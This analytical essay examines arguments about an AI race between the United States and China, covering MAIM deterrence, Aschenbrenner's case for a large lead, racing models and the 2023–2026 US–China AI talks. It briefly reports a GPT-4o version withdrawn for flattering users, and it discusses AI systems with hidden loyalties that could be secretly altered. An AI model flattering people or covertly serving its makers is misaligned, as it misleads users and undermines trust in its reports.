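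Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, thinks MAIM would make matters worse. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Peace then depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM bases stability on a standing threat of first strikes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the people who matter already believe in it, and that advances in hardware and algorithms would probably make it temporary.

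Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and that they hide, disperse and harden data centres rather than leave them exposed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also prioritise resilience over winning the race or slowing it. Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving through many small and uneven steps, so that no state suddenly faces defeat. He accepts that a single dramatic threshold could change his conclusion.

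The critics have the stronger argument until rivals can inspect each other's work. Sabotage might delay a dangerous project, but the targeted government cannot reliably tell a limited warning from the start of a war.

### Winning by a wide margin

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, draws the opposite lesson from the fear of a decisive lead. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he argues that the United States and its allies must reach superintelligence well ahead of China. He cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology defeated Iraq in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost tens of thousands of soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

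Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner expects the advantage to hold against countries that have them. In his account, better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, and swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage missiles. Fearon's objections about testing and countermeasures apply to all of these claims.

Aschenbrenner also wants a large lead for safety. A country two months ahead would have to rush through the most dangerous stage of AI development, while a country two years ahead could stop for six months to check that it still had control. He considers a safety treaty between equals "fanciful", because either side could break it and win. *Genesis* also warns that a tight race will make countries less cautious, but it treats the victory of a single unchecked power as one of the two bad outcomes.

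Aschenbrenner's plan does not explain why China would wait while America pulled ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues say that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI. If they are right, the lead that Aschenbrenner wants for safety would itself provoke sabotage, because the years in which America built that lead would be China's last chance to act.

### Is a faster race more dangerous?

Two contributors to the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about speed. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, thinks competition is already making AI companies careless. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers had only days or weeks with new models, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that better testing procedures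 explain part of the change. But companies kept releasing products with faults they could easily have found. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it flattered its users.

He fears the same haste will spread to military affairs. A state that thought its rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent might feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first, even with incomplete information". He calls this preemptive war, though his definition fits preventive war. He points out that the superpowers had years during the Cold War to develop hotlines and shared ideas about deterrence, while AI could change the balance in weeks or months.

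Brundage also describes a "flash war", in which automated systems react to one another so fast that serious fighting begins before people can intervene, without any leader having decided to attack. To address all these dangers, he proposes common safety and security standards, with ways to verify that countries follow them and incentives to take part.

Brundage's argument is the closest match to *Genesis*, which also warns of speed, worst-case assumptions and neglected safety. He is more explicit about a first strike than the book. But his evidence that companies would be careless is much stronger than his evidence that states would go to war, because a firm that rushes a product risks far less than a government that attacks a nuclear power.

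Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, believes that the greatest danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when governments will not know what their rivals can do or how they will react, and may miscalculate. A faster race would shorten this period, provided that governments could follow one another's progress through published tests and the amount of computing power in use. AGI might then help calm crises by predicting how each side would interpret the other's moves.

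*Genesis* shares Kreps's concern with uncertainty, but expects racing to make states more secretive, which would remove the openness her remedy depends on. Kreps acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that does not, and that China might prefer to hide its own. Her historical example is also awkward. She cites the crises between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other, but those crises came after the atomic bomb, so the new weapon did not end the ambiguity by itself.

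Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, the dangerous period she describes will be short even if AI development does not accelerate further.

### A race in which nobody attacks

A race can end in disaster without sabotage or war. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which presents a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

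Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI avoids disaster with probability s. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is enmity, or how much the team hates to lose. When e is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

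Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower must cut its own safety to just under s − d. Winning that way is worth about s − d to the follower, while losing is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore cuts its safety whenever s is greater than d/e, so the leader must keep its own safety down to d/e to stay ahead. With full enmity, the chance of disaster is 90 per cent if the lead is 0.1 and 50 per cent if it is 0.5. This supports Aschenbrenner's wish for a margin, as long as the follower cannot attack.

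Surprisingly, information increases the danger. Suppose two bitter enemies have capabilities that are random numbers between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both capabilities are public, the average lead is one third, and the average chance of disaster rises to about 67 per cent. This is because a team that knows its lead is small knows how far it must cut safety to stay ahead, while a team without that information may already be well ahead and gain nothing by cutting safety.

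The openness Kreps describes could therefore prevent a mistaken attack and still encourage reckless development. But the model's result gives little reason to think secrecy is safe in the situation *Genesis* describes, because the model's teams respond to uncertainty by weighing all the possibilities, while the book's leaders assume the worst.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares an AI race with a nuclear standoff. In its nuclear case, fear of retaliation restrains the attacker, because a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where I is the cost of acting, π the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, and D the damage if it does not. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must exceed 102 when π is 50 per cent, and 910 when it is 10 per cent.

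In the AI race, "preemption" means deploying first, and the severity of the catastrophe, D, does not affect the decision. Waiting does not avert the catastrophe, because the rival may cause it anyway, so the prospect of a worse one does not make either state more careful. Other models leave more room for restraint. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that accumulating risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

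*Genesis* has no such mathematics and specifies no red line. Its most distinctive contribution is to describe the fear that a government creates by imagining itself in its rival's position. It also describes a disinformation campaign against a rival's public, which does not appear in MAIM's steps or in Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions.

| Argument | Feared outcome | Who would act | Means | Remedy |
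|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Genesis* | Domination by one power, or a race nobody can control | Mainly the leader | Sabotage and disinformation | Talks between the United States and China |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A rival's monopoly on superintelligence, or loss of control | Any threatened rival | Spying, cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres | Deterrence by threat of sabotage |
| Aschenbrenner | Victory for an authoritarian state, or a reckless close race | China, or whoever leads | Theft of AI secrets, then new weapons | A large lead for democracies |
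| Brundage | Accidents, misuse and war | Hasty companies and frightened states | Weak safeguards and first strikes | Standards that states can verify |
| Kreps | Miscalculation before AGI arrives | States unsure of their rivals | Escalation in a crisis | Faster, more open development |
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | An unsafe AI wins the race | Competing developers | Cuts to safety | Less enmity and fewer competitors |

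## What did the authors propose, and what has come of it?

MAIM would keep the peace by threatening sabotage. *Genesis* instead suggests relying on negotiation, an international licensing body and, more surprisingly, AI itself.

### Talks modelled on the Cold War

The most practical proposal is a standing negotiation between the United States and China. According to Russia Matters' summary, the book argues that AI now makes it essential for the United States to talk to China, just as nuclear weapons made it essential to keep talking to the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

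Kissinger developed the idea further while still working on the book. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) urged Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to discuss AI privately, perhaps around that November's Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco. Each leader would explain how dangerous he thought AI was, what his government was doing about catastrophic uses, and how it stopped its companies from exporting the risks. A group of American and Chinese scientists would advise them. Formal negotiations would come later, along with an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites.

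Their evidence is that the Cold War superpowers shared some interests even while each was trying to get ahead. Neither wanted nuclear weapons to spread or terrorists to steal them. The two sides agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance. In 1972 they limited missile defences to avoid "crisis instability", in which one side feels it must strike first because it believes the other is about to. Striking first for that reason is preemption in the strict sense, though the passage is about nuclear missiles.

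Kissinger and Allison expected AI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies lead its development, inspectors cannot count software as they counted missiles, and the technology moves too fast for negotiations that last decades. The two men wanted limits in place before governments came to depend on AI for their security.

According to Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Kissinger also recommended AI arms control on his last foreign trip. He flew to Beijing in July 2023, aged 100, and met Xi.

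### Who would enforce the rules?

*Genesis* also suggests a supranational body that would license AI production facilities, refine datasets and regulate how AI operates. Reiss asks how such a body would detect and punish violators, and whether a government that wanted to use AI to suppress dissent would still be entitled to its benefits.

Another difficulty is that Kissinger's own article dismisses a proposal for a global body to control AI because leading states would have to give up some sovereignty. It also recalls that in 1946 the United States offered to hand its atomic weapons to a United Nations authority if every other country agreed not to build any, and the Soviet Union refused. An agency that inspects what states have built requires much less of them than one that decides what they may build, and the licensing body in *Genesis* looks more like the plan that failed in 1946.

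Reiss also doubts that other countries would accept being permanently subordinate under a joint US–China arrangement. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty offers some hope, since Kissinger and Allison count 186 countries that have promised under it not to build nuclear arsenals. But those countries could still have nuclear power stations, whereas a ban on the strongest AI models would deny them the medicines and industries those models might produce.

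The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* proposes another option, which does not require China's consent. It would extend the Australia Group, whose members coordinate controls on components for chemical and biological weapons, to cover AI tools that could help people build such weapons. This might slow the spread of dangerous models, but it would not address the rivalry between the two leading powers.

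### How would anyone check?

In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI's civilian and military uses are too alike for traditional arms control. An inspector can tell a battleship from a cargo ship at a distance, but many military drones look like civilian ones, and the same AI model may help design a drug or a weapon. Inspectors would have to look inside a system to find out what it is for, and they would see far more than the treaty covered.

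War on the Rocks describes the same trap, in which the access that convinces a rival that a state is keeping its word can also show the rival where to attack. With AI the problem may be worse, because an inspector who could examine a model thoroughly might also be able to copy it.

Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of states and companies that would make military AI systems distinguishable from civilian ones, changing the technology first so that a treaty could work later. Armed forces, however, have good reasons to use commercial models, and a cartel would have to persuade generals to give up the best available product. A *Financial Times* report that Ferguson quotes describes the Pentagon using Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude, alongside Palantir's targeting software, in the 2026 war with Iran.

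Some American critics oppose AI arms control altogether. The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, considers it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that negotiators can count and cap. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing in the institute's journal, assert that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. The institute adds that a slower race would suit China because China is behind. That motive is plausible, but it does not imply bad faith, since a country that is behind may also want a lasting agreement to protect it from the leader.

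A deeper obstacle is that the country in the lead may not want to stop. War on the Rocks points out that some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and vulnerable to each other. A country that hopes for a lasting monopoly has not accepted either of those conditions.

### Machines that keep the balance

Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt's boldest remedy relies partly on AI. In passages that Losey quotes from pp. 120–136 of the book, they suggest that the several superior intelligences they expect could act as "countervailing forces" and might maintain an equilibrium between states better than people can. They write that "non-human intelligence could thus manage its own emergence."

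*Genesis* proposes that AI do some of the restraining that people do in ordinary arms control, where they agree to limit their machines and then check on one another. The authors compare AI to the mediator in a bitter divorce, whom both spouses accept because each knows how selfish the other is. They want AI to start this work before new threats spread. They admit that this is risky, but think that depending on people to perform perfectly may be riskier.

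Unlike a mediator in a divorce, an American or Chinese AI would be built by one of the two parties. The other party would need to know that the system had no hidden loyalty to its makers, that they could not secretly alter it later, and how it would behave in a crisis nobody had been able to rehearse. Current methods of testing AI cannot reliably settle any of this, so the proposal replaces the problem of verifying a treaty with one that is at least as hard.

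The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the chapter's warnings about sabotage, because a system capable enough to keep the peace could also wreck a rival's programme. A balance of power doesn't guarantee peace either, as the outbreak of war in Europe in 1914 showed.

A narrower version looks more useful. The two governments could jointly build and test an AI inspector that examined a laboratory's work, reported only whether the laboratory had broken an agreed limit, and erased everything else it saw. Each side would still have to trust the inspector, but for a much smaller task than keeping world order.

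### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi did meet near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed to hold government talks on AI. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement. Reiss calls that year's AI meetings "all unproductive".

The two presidents got further in November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, describes this as their first substantive joint statement on AI and national security. Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser at the time, concedes that it may sound like an easy win. The promise guards against a machine launching a nuclear attack, but not against a president who decides to attack because a rival is pulling ahead in AI.

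The talks then lapsed. In July 2025 the United States and China each published AI plans, which the National Institute for Public Policy says reached opposite conclusions. Official dialogue resumed only after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first US–China dialogue on AI under his administration.

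The two sides gave conflicting reasons for talking. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said during the Beijing summit that China was interested in guardrails because America was ahead. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was pulling ahead. Some of this is boasting for domestic audiences. It may also be a current example of the race *Genesis* predicts, in which neither side can be sure who is winning.

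Chinese scholars have been fairly hopeful. A May commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising" and said the summit had moved the subject into a more pragmatic framework.

Xi visited Washington in September. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). But according to the Chinese account in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI.

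By the end of the visit, China and the United States had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI-related incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which is misleading for readers of *Genesis* because Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not machines far more intelligent than people.

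The incident channel addresses a weakness in the situation the book describes. If a training run fails and its owners suspect sabotage, they could ask the other government about it before retaliating. A guilty government could lie, and the arrangements are still vague. Two days before the leaders met again in November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

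Bessent set out the American aims in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This goes well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, if both governments understand it in the same way. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S.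 relations* (2026), reports Xi's call for AI to stay under human control but mentions no agreement on military operations. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader deal, but neither of the other two accounts uses the phrase "minimum guardrails".

Such a pledge would make an accidental war between automated systems less likely. It also departs from the idea of mechanical peacekeepers in *Genesis*, because both governments are promising to keep people in charge of their security.

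Trump has agreed to talks without accepting binding rules. When he and Xi agreed on the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. In Shenzhen he opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In July he had said that whoever wins the AI race is "probably going to win, period", a remark quoted with alarm in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). A president who believes that has little reason to accept limits on the leading country's research.

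Competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts named the new curbs among the threats to a fragile détente. Public reports do not make clear whether the promised November round took place separately from the summit. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

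None of these agreements limits what either country may build. They may help prevent accidents and misunderstandings, but they do not address the commitment problem, because the leading country can keep every promise and still gain a decisive advantage.

### Could China act first over Taiwan?

Niall Ferguson, who wrote the foreword to *Genesis*, makes the first-strike argument more explicitly than the book does. In his June 2026 paper, he suggests that America's lead in AI could push China to act before the gap becomes dangerous.

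Ferguson starts with Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. It found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. Anthropic estimated that others would match the model within six to 18 months. Ferguson compares this interval to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He argues that Xi might reasonably suppose that Washington would use its advantage in a cyberattack, and might therefore consider "getting its retaliation in first".

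Ferguson thinks the most likely move would be against Taiwan, whose chipmaker TSMC produces nearly all of the world's most advanced semiconductors, which China lacks. He borrows a scenario from Eyck Freymann in which China asserts a right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports, without invading or blockading the island. The United States would then have to choose between giving way and starting a fight. Ferguson thinks it would be badly placed to fight because the war with Iran had used up so many of its munitions.

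The customs scheme is the cleverest part of the argument, because China would have less to lose by acting and so would need less evidence first. If the scheme worked, China would also gain something useful, which it wouldn't by bombing an American data centre.

Ferguson calls the move preemptive. That word fits an effort to stop an imminent cyberattack, but not an attempt to get chips in order to change the future balance of power.

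Ferguson's evidence is mostly about the United States. He cites Mythos, the Pentagon's plans for an "AI-first" fighting force, and Anthropic's call for a lead of 12 to 24 months. His evidence of Chinese thinking is an article in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who recommends "research and prevention of potential risks from frontier technologies" and special protection for strategic assets. These are defensive measures, and the passage Ferguson quotes does not mention Taiwan or a first strike. He infers the rest from China's incentives and from what he calls the "paranoid psychology" of Marxist-Leninist leaders.

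The warning is a reasonable conjecture about what Xi might fear, but it does not establish his plans. Even a Chinese move against Taiwan would not prove the warning right, because Beijing claimed the island long before superintelligence became a concern.

The argument has other weak points. If China can match a model like Mythos within 18 months, it faces a temporary danger rather than permanent inferiority, so it has good reason to wait. The United States would also have less reason to spare TSMC's factories once China controlled them, because it would already have lost the computing advantage they provide. This weakens Ferguson's case for dismissing threats to destroy the factories, which is that America's own advantage depends on them.

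His remedy is close to Kissinger's. He wants the two countries to negotiate an AI arms control agreement and use their joint dominance to stop models as powerful as Mythos from spreading. In the first Cold War, he says, the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up. He thinks China needs limits now because it is behind. Critics cite that gap as a reason to distrust Beijing, but he considers it a reason to make a deal.

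The chip restrictions complicate that bargain. If China would risk a crisis to obtain advanced semiconductors, each new restriction gives it more reason to do so. Yet Bessent told CNBC that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy under licence, because it was trying to develop its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. The sooner it succeeds in developing those chips, the less it would gain from controlling TSMC.
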